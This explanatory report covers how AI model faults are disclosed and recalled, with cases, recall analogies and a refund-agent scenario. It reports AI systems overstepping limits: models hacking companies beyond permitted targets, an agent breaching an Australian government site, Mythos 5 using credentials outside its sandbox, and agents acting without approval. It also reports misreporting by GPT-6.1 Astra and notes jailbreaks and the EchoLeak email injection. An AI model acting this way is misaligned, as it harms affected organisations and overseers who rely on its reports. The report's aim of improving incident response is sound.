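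Irregular privately warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. It could also reach the other developers because it knew which of them had used the faulty environment. Anthropic could not have identified them itself. Anthropic's warnings to the affected organisations also mattered, because neither of the two it could reach at first had noticed anything.

The public found out much later. Google's announcement came seven weeks after Anthropic's. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google had learned of the incidents at the end of July and thought it did not need to disclose them publicly. When a reporter asked Irregular on August 7 whether any other clients were affected, the company would not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular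 later said it had already told Google by then.

There is a reasonable case for Google's silence. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's security team contacted the affected organisations and that Irregular repaired its test environment. By July 30 Anthropic had also publicly urged other developers to search their records, so companies that used a different supplier already had the most important warning.

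Google held back evidence about how models behave. Its model stopped when it identified the companies it had reached as real. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 identified a system as real and carried on, while a newer research model stopped. Other developers could have used this comparison to decide what to test in their own models. The separate announcements also hid the incidents' common cause. Constantin points out that for months the press treated the incidents as unrelated breakouts, when they came largely from one supplier's mistake.

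In a separate case that summer, a private warning came more slowly. The UK's AI Security Institute detected on July 28 that models in one of its tests had gone beyond their permitted targets, and it contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI six days later, on August 3. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the case the next day and promised to agree with outside testers on clearer rules for when they should notify it of an incident.

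Contracts with testers could also slow down warnings. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside testers can publish because they were worried about trade secrets. If such terms also restrict what a tester may tell its other clients, a supplier in Irregular's position might need a developer's permission before warning that developer's competitors. A contract could avoid this by always allowing the tester to report a fault in its own equipment to every client that used it.

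### OpenAI's notice about the Medicare incident

Developers sometimes have to warn an organisation outside the AI industry. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

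OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a search through billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the incident and at least 29 days after the team had recorded it. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long.

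The email contained much of what a useful notice needs. OpenAI described the weakness and what the model had done, said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it sent the email to an address where members of the public report security problems. Services Australia's staff first saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the weakness nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

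Each delay had a different cause. Finding one incident among billions of runs takes time, and better monitoring in June would have helped most. OpenAI largely controlled the four weeks before the email, and could have sent a short first notice in August and added details later. After September 10, the delay was mostly on the Australian side, though OpenAI could have shortened it by calling the agency or writing to the national coordinator as well.

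On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behavior by its models and promised to publish such reports regularly (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). By early October, it had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them (McKay, *OpenAI Has Sent Notices of Sketchy AI Behavior to Over 100 Organizations*, 2026). A company sending this many notices needs a current contact for each recipient, and each recipient needs someone to read the notices.

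### How outside researchers can report a flaw

People outside AI companies discover many of the flaws in their models. Amazon's researchers could report the Fable 5 jailbreak directly to Anthropic, in which Amazon is a large investor. An independent researcher usually lacks such contacts, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the official channels are a poor substitute.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products and to a form for legal complaints, neither of which allows a researcher to explain how a jailbreak works. Google argues that a disclosure programme is unsuitable because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper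 and Gleave reply that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But researchers have to be accepted into the programmes and sign confidentiality agreements, and the companies grade the reports by criteria that the researchers cannot see. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are fixed. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on both companies' models and reports it to one may therefore not be free to tell the other.

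Anthropic's newer channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks, set up after the suspension of Fable 5, has more open terms. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Researchers may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, and they may publish it once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Longer secrecy is easier to defend for biological weapons than for most software flaws, but that doesn't justify withholding a warning from another developer whose model has the same weakness.

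Barton-Cooper and Gleave both look for jailbreaks in their work and would gain from better terms, but they also know the channels from experience. Transluce has responded to similar problems by setting its own conditions. It may publish without advance notice if a developer has no reasonable policy protecting researchers or has a record of retaliating against them. If Transluce suspects that other models share a security flaw, it may warn their developers and the companies that host them, but it accepts that a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from following this policy.

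*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre of MIT, Ruth Appel of Stanford and colleagues, makes a broader proposal. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises its three parts. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, so that developers could reproduce them and sort them by urgency. Developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. A Disclosure Coordination Center would track known flaws and what developers had done about them, and would help reports of shared flaws reach everyone concerned.

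Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar organisation to grade each report, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited time to fix the flaw. It would also publish figures on how long fixes take. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can choose whether to respond.

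Meserole told Congress that policymakers should strengthen existing channels rather than create entirely new ones, because trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. That is a good argument for a Forum member that wants to warn another member quickly, but it doesn't help a researcher who has no access to the Forum's channel or a developer outside the Forum that needs the warning. A central organisation would have a different weakness, because it would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks that criminals would want to steal. It could reduce that risk by passing the full prompts directly to the developers and keeping only a description.

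### Weaknesses in encryption found by unreleased models

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that online encryption depends on. The companies made the discoveries separately while testing what their models could do, and reported them to the US government before the public announcement, according to *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

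The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models so the models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. The story dates the discoveries only to "recent months", so the length of the delay before publication is unclear. It mentions no separate warning to other developers.

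Withdrawing an AI model would not remove the weaknesses, which the companies say have always existed in the mathematics. Two companies' models have already found them, so another developer's model could too. The new safeguards therefore protect against this only until a model without them becomes equally capable. This is a strong reason to warn other developers, who could then add similar safeguards before releasing such a model. But a warning precise enough to tell them what to block would also reveal where to look for the weaknesses, and the more people receive it, the more likely it is to leak.

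Banks, hospitals and other organisations that use encryption need to know how soon to replace it. The clearest guidance in the announcement is the two companies' own timetable. They are moving their systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and their most critical systems sooner. US and British authorities had set the start of 2031 as their goal for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A hospital working towards the official date now has a reason to ask its suppliers whether it can move sooner.

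## Tracing and notifying everyone who built on the model

A company can warn a competitor directly, but a warning to a model's users may have to pass through a reseller, a software firm and an employer. Each of them has to recognise that the warning concerns one of their products and work out whom to tell next.

In the calendar example, the developer's filter protects future bookings, but patients have already lost appointments, and only their clinics can find out which ones, so the clinics need a notice even though the developer fixed the model without their help.

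### Where a warning stops

The developer can email the businesses that buy from it directly. If a software firm buys the model through a reseller such as AWS, the reseller has the customer list and must forward the notice. This can happen quickly. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, customers of the reseller APIYI heard 95 minutes after Anthropic posted its own notice. Customers notice a shutdown even without a notice, because their requests fail, but a clinic may not notice if its assistant silently cancels appointments.

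The software firm must then work out whether it used the faulty version. This is difficult if its settings contain a name such as "chat-latest", which OpenAI reassigns from one model to the next. The notice should give the dates when each name pointed to the faulty version, and the firm should record which version answered each request.

The clinic may never have heard of the model, because its contract mentions only the appointment assistant. If the firm forwards the developer's email unchanged, the clinic's manager may reasonably delete it. The firm needs to rewrite the notice to include its own product's name, the affected dates and what to look for in the calendar.

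Developers have no customer list for models that people download. Hugging Face lets people who upload an adapted model name the model they started from. It displays these links, so it could put a warning on every declared descendant. This would miss undeclared descendants and copies that companies offer under another name, as OctoAI did with WizardLM 2. Partnership on AI suggests that developers build "fingerprints" into open models to make them traceable, but acknowledges that determined people may find ways to remove the fingerprints.

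### How small losses add up

Suppose ten resellers each supply ten software firms, and each firm serves ten clinics. At each step, the notice reaches 80% of the direct customers of the organisations that have it.

| Recipients | Total | Supplied by someone who has the notice | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Software firms | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Clinics | 1,000 | 640 | 512 |

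Only about half of the clinics hear of the danger (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), although everyone who passed the notice on can report an 80% success rate. If the two resellers that missed the notice supply half of the software firms, it reaches only 320 clinics.

If the success rate at each step rose to 95%, the notice would reach about 857 clinics. If the developer instead skipped a step by contacting the software firms directly, with each remaining step still succeeding 80% of the time, the notice would reach 640. Adding a second route, such as a public announcement seen by half of the remaining clinics, would raise the original 512 to 756.

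### Car recalls

In US car law, a recall includes repairs, so a software update can count as a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car safety regulator, runs the system. Under its *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), a manufacturer that decides a defect affects safety has five working days to report it. The first report must identify the vehicles and describe the defect, and other details can follow. The manufacturer must also explain how the recalled vehicles differ from similar ones it isn't recalling. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to explain why it restricted one model but left a closely related one on sale.

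The five days start when the company decides that the defect affects safety, which may be long after its engineers first noticed something wrong.

If a supplier has sold a faulty part to several car makers, it must report the part to NHTSA and give the name, address and phone number of every manufacturer that bought it. Each car maker must then report the cars it put the part in. AI has no close equivalent. Under such a rule in July 2026, Irregular would have had to give a regulator a list of all the developers that had used its faulty test environment.

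The car maker then has 60 days to notify owners, whom it can usually find through state registration records. It writes to them by first-class mail, in envelopes marked "SAFETY RECALL NOTICE". In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to require electronic notices too, and the agency was still working on the rule ten years later. NHTSA's *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* (2025) proposes that makers first try to contact each owner individually, and use broader electronic means only for owners they cannot reach. The agency had found direct messages most effective in the recalls of Takata airbags, which involved more than a dozen car makers. NHTSA can also order further notices if too few owners respond.

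Many recalled cars nevertheless remain unrepaired. NHTSA found that 60% of the vehicles that major makers recalled between 2014 and 2018 had been repaired by the fifth quarter of the recall. Recall Masters, a company that works with car dealers on recalls, counted more than 28 million affected vehicles in 2025, including 8.19 million in 119 software recalls, according to Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026). Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025’s recalled vehicles, report finds* reports that 50.3% of the vehicles recalled in 2025 had been repaired by February 2026, although many individual recalls had passed 90%. A few very large recalls, or recalls announced late in the year, could account for the difference. Over the long term, completion tends to level off between 75% and 87%.

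### Recalls of medicines and medical devices

Medicines pass through wholesalers and pharmacies, so their makers rarely know who has taken them. To deal with this, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks companies in its recall guidelines to choose a recall depth, which is how far down the supply chain the recall should go. A recall can stop at wholesalers, continue to retailers such as pharmacies, or extend to patients and other users. The choice depends mainly on how dangerous the product is and how much of it is already in use.

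Everyone who receives a recall notice should follow its instructions and, where necessary, pass it on to their own customers. The notice should give recipients an easy way to report whether they have any of the product. The company can then follow up with those who have not answered.

An effectiveness check separately tests whether the notice arrived and people acted on it. The company contacts recipients by visit, phone or letter. The FDA's guidelines have five levels of checking, from contacting every recipient (level A) to contacting none (level E). Level C means contacting 10% of recipients, and level D means contacting 2%.

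An AI developer could use the same methods. A notice about the calendar fault should reach the clinics and, through them, the patients who lost appointments. A notice about a jailbreak that the developer has already blocked might go only to the software firms, because a clinic receptionist could not act on it.

Effectiveness checks are harder, because the developer has no list of clinics to sample. It could ask the software firms to phone some of their customers, but only firms that received the notice would do so. In the example above, those 64 firms serve 640 clinics, of which 512 have been warned. The check would therefore give an estimate of 80%, when the notice has actually reached 51% of all clinics. The developer would get a better estimate by choosing clinics from a public directory and asking which assistant they use and whether they have received a warning.

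### Waymo's recall over stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled its driving software in December 2025. Its cars stopped or slowed down for school buses with flashing red lights, but sometimes drove on before the lights turned off or the bus pulled in its stop sign.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to two parts of the software. One was an older feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The other was a new method for predicting what other road users will do, which Waymo introduced in a release dated August 20. With the new method, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

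| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 22 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in the first known case |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the fault and write a correction |
| October 30 | A company committee decides to release the correction ahead of the normal schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs it on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
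| December 10 | Waymo files its report with NHTSA |

Waymo completed the recall 23 days before it filed the report. It knew which software each affected car had, and it owned them all, so it had no other owners or dealers to notify. It knew of no collisions caused by the fault, but linked 12 traffic citations to it.

Waymo installed the correction on 100% of its cars, but that completion rate doesn't measure whether they stopped passing school buses. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained of five violations after November 5, when Waymo assured it that updates were in place. Some cars did not get the update until November 17, so those five cases are weak evidence that the correction failed. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed the correction was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo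 agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. Waymo's recall report does not mention remote assistants, so correcting the fault it describes would not have prevented this mistake.

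On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Later changes may have solved the problem, but a car can illegally pass a school bus without getting a citation.

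Waymo's later recalls also show that "complete" can mean several things. In May 2026 the company reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that every affected car had received an interim remedy, not a final one. For a recall over freeway construction zones, Waymo combined new software with changes to how it ran the service, and began returning to freeways on June 25 (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped for police hand signals.

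### What carries over to AI models

A developer that runs its own model can correct it for everyone at once, as Waymo did. But Waymo operated the one product it was correcting, while a language model may be part of thousands of products that its developer has never seen.

Suppose the developer retrains the appointment model to ask for confirmation before it cancels anything. One clinic's assistant works overnight, when nobody is there to answer, so by morning it has moved no appointments. Another firm's software requires every reply to end with a list of changes, so it stops working when it receives a question instead. A third product works better than before. Waymo's fault arose in a similar way, when a change to one part of its software made an older feature malfunction.

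Software firms that build on the model need a notice about the correction as well as the danger. It should explain what will change and when, and include a test they can run on their own products. If the fault is mild, the developer could keep the old version available for a week or two while firms adapt, but if it is severe, the developer may have to switch everyone at once and warn them that some products will break.

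US car makers report progress to NHTSA every quarter. They count repaired vehicles, vehicles that turned out not to need repair, and vehicles they could not reach, with reasons such as export or theft. AI developers could also keep separate counts, but would be able to fill in only some of them:

| What to count | Model the developer runs | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the faulty version | The developer can measure it exactly | Nobody knows how many copies are running |
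| Businesses notified | The developer knows its direct customers, and resellers can report the rest | Only those that register or reply |
| Products tested after the correction | Only if software firms report back | Only if whoever runs the copy reports back |
| Harm already done and put right | Clinics and other deployers have to check | Clinics and other deployers have to check |

The first count can reach 100% within a day while the last remains near zero. A developer that publishes only the first count would make the recall look finished even though patients were still missing appointments.

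Car recalls also depend on each vehicle having its own identification number, which owners can enter on NHTSA's website to check whether their car is affected. A similar service for AI products would help clinics that no notice has reached. A clinic could enter the name and version of its assistant and learn whether it is affected, without the software firm having to reveal publicly which model it uses. But the service would work only if software firms had registered their products, which would require them to know which models those products use.

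### Inventories of AI components

Software companies already use inventories called software bills of materials, which list a product's components the way a food packet lists ingredients. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, a company can search its inventories for products that contain it. In 2021 the US Commerce Department published the minimum information these inventories should include, such as each component's supplier, name and version, and which other components depend on it.

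Two widely used formats for these inventories now cover AI. CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP, added machine-learning models in 2023. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added AI models and datasets in 2024. Both can record a model's type, limitations, test performance and training data. SPDX also has fields for energy use and for whether training involved sensitive personal information.

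In a recall, the most useful inventory entries are those that link models to one another. CycloneDX can list a model's ancestors and descendants, and SPDX can record that one component descends from another. If the developer traced the calendar fault to a base model, a software firm with complete inventories could quickly find every product that contains one of that model's descendants. CycloneDX can also list the outside services a product uses, such as a model it calls through an API.

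A matching product may still be safe, for example if it lacks permission to delete calendar entries. CycloneDX therefore lets a company record that a flaw affects its product, that the product contains the component but is not affected, or that the company is still investigating. The firm could send this record to its clinics with the notice, so they don't waste time on assistants that cannot delete entries.

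These formats have fields for the information, but somebody has to fill them in. A developer may keep its training data secret, in which case the software firm cannot list it. If the firm records only "chat-latest", its inventory will be out of date as soon as OpenAI moves the name to another model. The firm may also change its assistant's standing instructions several times a week, and each change can determine whether a fault in the model causes harm.

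A complete public inventory could also help attackers find every product that shares a weak filter. The software firm could instead give the full inventory to its customers in confidence, or keep it and promise in its contracts to search it whenever a warning arrives. The second arrangement reveals less, but the clinic has to rely on the firm to do the search. A clinic that uses AI for urgent appointments would have good reason to ask for at least the model's name, its exact version and the company that runs it.

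## What downstream providers do when a warning arrives

Suppose an online shoe shop has built a customer-service agent on another company's AI model. An agent is an AI product that can take actions through other software as well as answer questions. The shop's agent looks up orders, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds, and its standing instructions require it to get a staff member's approval for any refund above $50. One Saturday, the model's developer emails the shop. While testing a new model, the developer found that the model sometimes acts without permission when an approval is slow to arrive. The older version that the shop uses has the same fault, and in the developer's tests it went ahead in about 2% of the runs in which it should have waited.

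The shop is both the downstream provider and the deployer of this agent. It has to work out the danger itself, because the developer may not know that the agent can issue refunds. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published through the standards consortium OASIS Open, makes developers responsible for a model's robustness and built-in safeguards. Companies that build on the model or use it are responsible for the instructions they give it, the filters around it and incident detection.

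Most guidance for these companies is about attacks. CoSAI follows the incident-response guide from NIST, the US standards institute. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) has a chapter on attacks against model suppliers. NIST asks in a set of slides, *AI Incident Response*, whether existing guidance is sufficient for AI, and lists attacks on AI as the first of two areas to work on. The shop has no attacker to keep out, so it needs to adapt some of the advice.

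There is little measured evidence of how well companies could respond. OWASP cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which fewer than half of organisations were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI. The survey result concerns security in general and doesn't show how many companies could switch off a particular tool on a weekend. The suspension of Fable 5 was also a weak test. *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, points out that most large companies had not yet built the model into their products in any important way.

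### Checking the notice and finding the model

The email could be fake. A criminal could send one to trick the shop into typing its API key into a fake website, or into sending customers' messages to a "repaired" model that the criminal runs. So the shop should confirm the warning through a route it already knows, such as the developer's status page, and ignore any links or phone numbers in the email.

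A person should check the warning. If a provider lets an AI assistant read its mail, a fake notice could contain hidden instructions for the assistant. OWASP describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract confidential data just by sending an email. Researchers at Aim Security discovered the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it before it harmed any customers.

Too much suspicion is also a risk, because the shop may spend a whole weekend waiting for someone to confirm a genuine warning. Meanwhile, it can take steps that are easy to undo, such as pausing refunds. It should wait for confirmation before it installs software, hands over a key or sends data to a new address.

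The shop also has to find every product that uses the model. An inventory of AI components makes this quick. Without one, the shop can search its code for the model's name, its invoices for the developer's name, and its network records for requests to the developer's API. OWASP recommends logging the model version and the originating system for each request. The shop has to ask outside suppliers whether their software uses the model. Forrester advises companies to find out in advance which models their suppliers use and whether those suppliers have tested a replacement.

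Suppose the shop finds four uses:

| Use of the model | What it can do | Does it ever have to wait for approval? | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent | Issue refunds and change addresses | Yes, for refunds above $50 | Stop refunds |
| Stock-ordering agent | Order shoes from manufacturers | Yes, for orders above $2,000 | Turn orders into drafts for a manager |
| Product descriptions | Write text for staff to publish | No | Leave it running |
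| Delivery tool from another firm | Unknown | Unknown | Ask the firm, and limit the tool to reading orders |

The stock-ordering agent could do the most damage, but the email went to the customer-service team, which may not know that agent exists.

The shop's tests need to reproduce the conditions in the notice, and a few chats without a failure would not show that the agent is safe. The shop should connect a copy of the agent to a dummy payment system and delay the approvals, since an agent that gets every approval immediately has no reason to go ahead without one.

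### Removing the refund tool

The shop already tells the agent to wait for approval, but the model sometimes doesn't follow that instruction, so wording it more firmly may not fix the fault. Another model might do better, but the shop would have to test it first, and the change would affect every conversation, including those about shoe sizes.

If the shop removes the refund tool, the agent cannot issue a refund, whatever the model outputs. It can still answer questions, look up orders and prepare refund requests for staff. CoSAI advises companies to contain a faulty agent by disabling its tools and checking that it has only the permissions it needs. In September 2026, CoSAI announced a paper on AI security in a blog post subtitled "Why Authorization Can't Live Inside the Model".

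Suppose the shop gets 40 refund requests a day, ten of them above $50, and an unauthorised refund costs it $150 on average. At a failure rate of 2%, the expected loss is $30 a day. Issuing all 40 refunds by hand takes about two hours of staff time, which costs more than $30. But the $30 estimate only holds if customers don't know about the fault. If word spreads that asking again sometimes works, a hundred people might try it in one evening. If each of them makes up to 50 attempts, and each attempt has a separate 2% chance of working, about 64 will get a refund and the shop will lose around $9,500.

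The shop has to block refunds in the payment system as well as in the agent's settings. The agent reaches the payment system with a credential, a digital key that identifies it. If the credential still works, the agent may be able to use it another way, for example through a general tool for running code. This is a realistic concern because Mythos 5 used credentials from outside its sandbox in Anthropic's tests. Each agent should have its own credential, because cancelling one that the checkout also uses will stop staff from issuing refunds too.

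OWASP advises companies to revoke or rotate their keys to a compromised model. The shop's agent uses these keys to send requests to the model, so revoking them would stop the whole agent. Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one, which keeps out anyone who has copied the old one. That would not help the shop, because its agent would use the new key to keep sending requests to the compromised model.

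If a warning arrives on a Saturday, the person on duty may not have the authority to act on it. CoSAI recommends deciding in advance who can act and when. In its example, an engineer takes the model offline, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, and lawyers advise.

Even without the tool, the agent may promise refunds it cannot issue. OWASP reports that Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger false information about bereavement fares, and that a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The shop could state in the chat window that only staff can approve refunds, and filter out replies that promise them.

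### Keeping the records

CoSAI advises companies to copy the evidence before they contain an incident. A company can safely cancel an AI agent's credential first, because that erases nothing. But it should copy its records before it changes the agent's instructions, clears the agent's memory or switches the model version. CoSAI lists clearing the memory as a way to contain some faults, but doing so could delete the conversations that show what went wrong.

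The shop needs the customers' messages, the standing instructions, the exact model version, the model's raw output and a log of every tool the agent used. A model can give different answers to the same question, so the shop cannot recreate a lost conversation by running it again. The shop should also keep the payment system's log, because a model that acts without permission may misreport what it did, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did in testing. The agent's summary of a refund is therefore poor evidence that somebody approved it.

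If the shop normally deletes chats after 30 days, someone has to stop the deletion that weekend. Keeping every chat forever is a poor alternative because chats contain names and addresses. CoSAI also acknowledges that storage is limited and suggests that companies decide during product design what to keep.

### What a second supplier protects against

Companies often hear that they should have a second model supplier, which is good advice for outages. If two suppliers are each down 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once only 0.01% of the time. That is about four minutes a month, compared with seven hours for one supplier.

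Other problems may affect both suppliers. A company that bought Fable 5 from both Anthropic and AWS would have lost it from both in June 2026. What a fallback protects against depends on what it has in common with the usual model:

| Fallback | Seller's outage | Developer withdraws the model | Fault in one model | Fault shared by several developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model from another seller | Helps | No help | No help | No help |
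| Another model from the same developer | Helps if a different company runs it | Helps if it stays on sale | Helps unless the models share the fault | Probably no help |
| A model from another developer | Helps if a different company runs it | Helps | Helps | No help if it has the fault |
| Staff and an ordinary web form | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The shop gets 300 refund requests above $50 in a 30-day month, so its current model would issue about six unauthorised refunds. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a second developer's model has the same fault at the same rate. Switching to it would reduce the expected number to 2.4, while removing the refund tool would reduce it to zero. The 40% is a guess, and the shop is unlikely to improve it without tests because it cannot see what training data or contractors the two developers share.

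A replacement model can also introduce new faults, and Forrester warns that companies may have to redesign their software to switch between models. For example, a payment system may expect amounts in cents, which the old model always supplied. If the new model enters "45" for a $45 refund, the customer receives 45 cents. The new model may also treat a customer's "yes, I approve" as approval from staff.

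The shop can find such problems before a warning arrives by running a few hundred old chats through the replacement model, with a dummy payment system. It should repeat the test whenever either model or the agent's instructions change. It should also ask how much traffic the second supplier can handle, because other customers may switch at the same time.

### The FoloToy teddy bear

In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that had tested several AI toys, issued a public warning about Kumma, a $99 teddy bear for children made by the Singapore toymaker FoloToy. The bear contained a microphone and speaker. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose other models on a website.

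*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bear told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In conversations of up to an hour, it also discussed sexual practices in explicit detail and introduced new ones itself. When the testers switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, the bear explained step by step how to light a match. The testers were adults who sometimes pressed the bear on sexual topics, and they acknowledged that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions.

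Kumma gave dangerous information with both suppliers' models, so having a second supplier did not make it safe. The report does not show that the models had exactly the same fault, because it does not compare their answers to the same questions. Results for another toy in the tests suggest that the maker's own safeguards matter a great deal. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket, also seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's technology, but it refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in longer conversations. The exact model in Grok is unknown, and it may account for some of the difference.

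PIRG published its report on November 13. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy's access to its models for violating its policies. Futurism reported that FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only its Kumma bear, but then suspended sales of all its products and announced a safety audit. This stopped only new sales, though some headlines called it a recall. OpenAI's decision could also affect bears that children already had, if those bears used its models.

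FoloToy resumed sales later that month, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement". It is unclear which model the bear then used. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that the choices on FoloToy's website included two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, though neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. An AFP story published by eNCA, *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, reports that the website listed Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

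PIRG retested the bear in December and found that it no longer explained sexual fetishes or how to light matches (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). This is better evidence than FoloToy's own audit, but these topics had made the news, so any repair would have dealt with them first.

In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy still had no access, although FoloToy was advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened an account under another name or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Opening an account would have been easy, since OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked PIRG for little more than an email address and a credit card when it signed up as a developer. Only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether children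 would use it. An AI company that doesn't ask will struggle to identify which of its customers are toymakers when it needs to warn them.

### Checking past refunds and telling customers

Stopping the refund tool doesn't undo refunds the agent has already issued. OWASP advises companies to reassess everything a compromised model produced, and to check it with another supplier's model or their own tools. The shoe shop's payment records are a better check than a second model, which might have the same fault. Staff can check that every refund above $50 has a matching approval.

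If the shop has used the faulty version for 90 days, it has had about 900 requests above $50 and should expect around 18 unauthorised refunds. If it finds 60, the fault is more common in the shop than in the developer's tests, and the developer needs to know. Complaints would be a poor measure of the fault, because few customers complain about receiving a refund. The shop should also check the addresses the agent changed, because the warning was about the agent acting without permission, which can include changing addresses as well as issuing refunds.

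Some refunds may have been in progress when the shop cancelled the credential. If staff reissue every refund that looks unfinished, some customers will get their money twice, so staff should check the payment system first.

Customers whose parcels went to the wrong address need a personal message and a replacement. Those waiting for a refund need to know that staff now handle refunds and how long theirs will take. The shop should not explain how to trigger the fault until the refund tool is off in its own agent and in those of other shops that use the same model.

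Customers may need more help when the product stops working. Harding recalls that the makers of Moxie, an $800 robot companion for children, went out of business in 2024, and parents had to tell their children that the robot would no longer talk to them. A toymaker that has to switch off an unsafe toy could give parents advice on how to explain the shutdown to their children.

### Restoring refunds

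If the developer announces after two weeks that it has repaired the model, the shop should ask what caused the fault and how the developer tested the repair. OWASP recommends requesting a detailed report from the supplier. But the developer has not tested the shop's agent, so the shop needs to repeat its own tests with late approvals, including situations the original notice didn't cover. It should also test ordinary refunds, in case the repaired model now asks for approval every time.

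CoSAI recommends restoring a service in phases, with extra monitoring and approval from managers at important stages. For example, an agent that handles refunds could spend the first week proposing them while staff issue them and record any they would have refused. If that goes well, the agent could issue refunds up to $20, and later up to $50.

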